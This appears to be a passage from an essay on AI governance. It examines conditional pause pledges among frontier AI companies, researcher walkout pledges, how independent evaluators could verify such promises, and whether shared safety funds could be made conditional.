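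Requiring *N* signatures at every company makes the condition hard to satisfy. If each of the seven companies independently has a 90% chance of reaching *N*, the pledge has a 48% chance of taking effect. If the two Chinese companies each have only a 30% chance, the pledge's chance falls to about 5%. Leaving those two out of the condition would raise it to 59%, but they could then continue while the others lost staff.

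The researchers could also lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal would probably let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, so some might withdraw as the total approached the trigger. Once the names were public, the only penalty for breaking the promise would be damage to the signatory's reputation.

Nobody has launched the pledge. The many signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* don't show that the pledge would succeed, because signing that letter required much less sacrifice. The proposal's author accepts that a walkout may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

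### Pause first, or promise to pause?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer a request from the blogger Scott Alexander. If Amodei thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if it included all relevant parties, Alexander wants him to say so. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose even such a pause.

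Amodei's first reason against a long pause would disappear if China paused too, but his other two would remain. Anthropic might accept a conditional agreement, as its June statement suggested, if the first reason is decisive. But if the other two are enough on their own, no promise from a rival would make a long pause attractive to the company.

Even companies that want to pause together may struggle with a conditional promise. Irving pointed out that they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about each other, which he thinks firms rarely do.

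Suppose two companies would each gain 10 by pausing together, but a company that paused while the other secretly continued would lose 30. Each should pause only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will too. If each independently has a 70% chance of finding the evidence strong enough, both will pause only 49% of the time, even though both would gain from pausing together.

Now suppose one company pauses first, as Irving proposes, and resumes if the other doesn't follow. If it loses 3 during this initial pause, pausing is worthwhile when the other is more than 30% likely to follow. The company knows its maximum loss in advance, provided it can tell afterwards whether its rival has really joined, so Irving's alternative reduces the need for good evidence but doesn't remove it.

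Anthropic's six-week delay resembles such a trial, except that any extension depends on Anthropic's own progress. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and safety work isn't good enough by January. This condition gives OpenAI and Google no new reason to slow down.

### Who would check?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. It adds that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. But the prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

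Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given these evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative reports that METR, one of the leading evaluation groups, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic forbids outside reviewers of its risk reports to have close personal ties to its staff, but the rule doesn't mention the reviewers' donors.

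Even a perfectly independent evaluator at Anthropic would verify only Anthropic's side of a conditional promise. Anthropic also has to know what OpenAI is doing. If the same evaluators worked at both companies, they could tell each one whether the other had met the condition without revealing its secrets. Both companies would first have to agree on what the evaluators could disclose.

| Text | Who must act | Trigger | Who judges the trigger | Does it bind? |
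|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three promises | Anthropic | Its lead, or its competitors' safety | Anthropic | No, its board can change them |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | No, it gives permission |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government | None | – | No, it is a request |
| White House accord | Six companies | None | – | No, it is voluntary |
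| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | A new frontier model | Anthropic | No, it is an experiment |
| Researchers' pledge | Individual signatories | *N* signatures at each developer | The website's operator | Only through reputation |

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. A competitor that slowed down because of Anthropic's promises could therefore get no advance notice that they had changed.

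### Promises of money

AI companies also contribute to shared funds for safety research. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI joined later. The launch announcements don't include any rule making one funder's money depend on another's, though the private agreements might.

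AI companies have promised restraint if others do the same, which is hard to verify, but they have apparently made no such promises about money, which would be easier to verify. A bank can confirm a transfer, a third party can hold the funds in escrow until everyone has paid, and half the money still buys some research. A delay can't be held in escrow, and a company that keeps its promise to wait may lose customers every day to one that doesn't. Joint research is also legally safer than a joint delay in the United States, where the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risks for competitors that do research together.

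Small contributions may not need a condition, because a company can value the publicity or the research enough to pay alone. A condition would be more useful for raising larger sums. Anthropic is reportedly paying Accenture $200 million a year, which is 20 times the Frontier Model Forum's initial fund. Four companies could raise the same amount if each offered an extra $50 million a year on the condition that the other three did too.

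Deposits could also back a promise to delay training, if evaluators could tell when a company started. But each deposit would have to exceed what the company expected to gain by starting early, which for a leading developer could be far more than any such developer has given to a safety fund.
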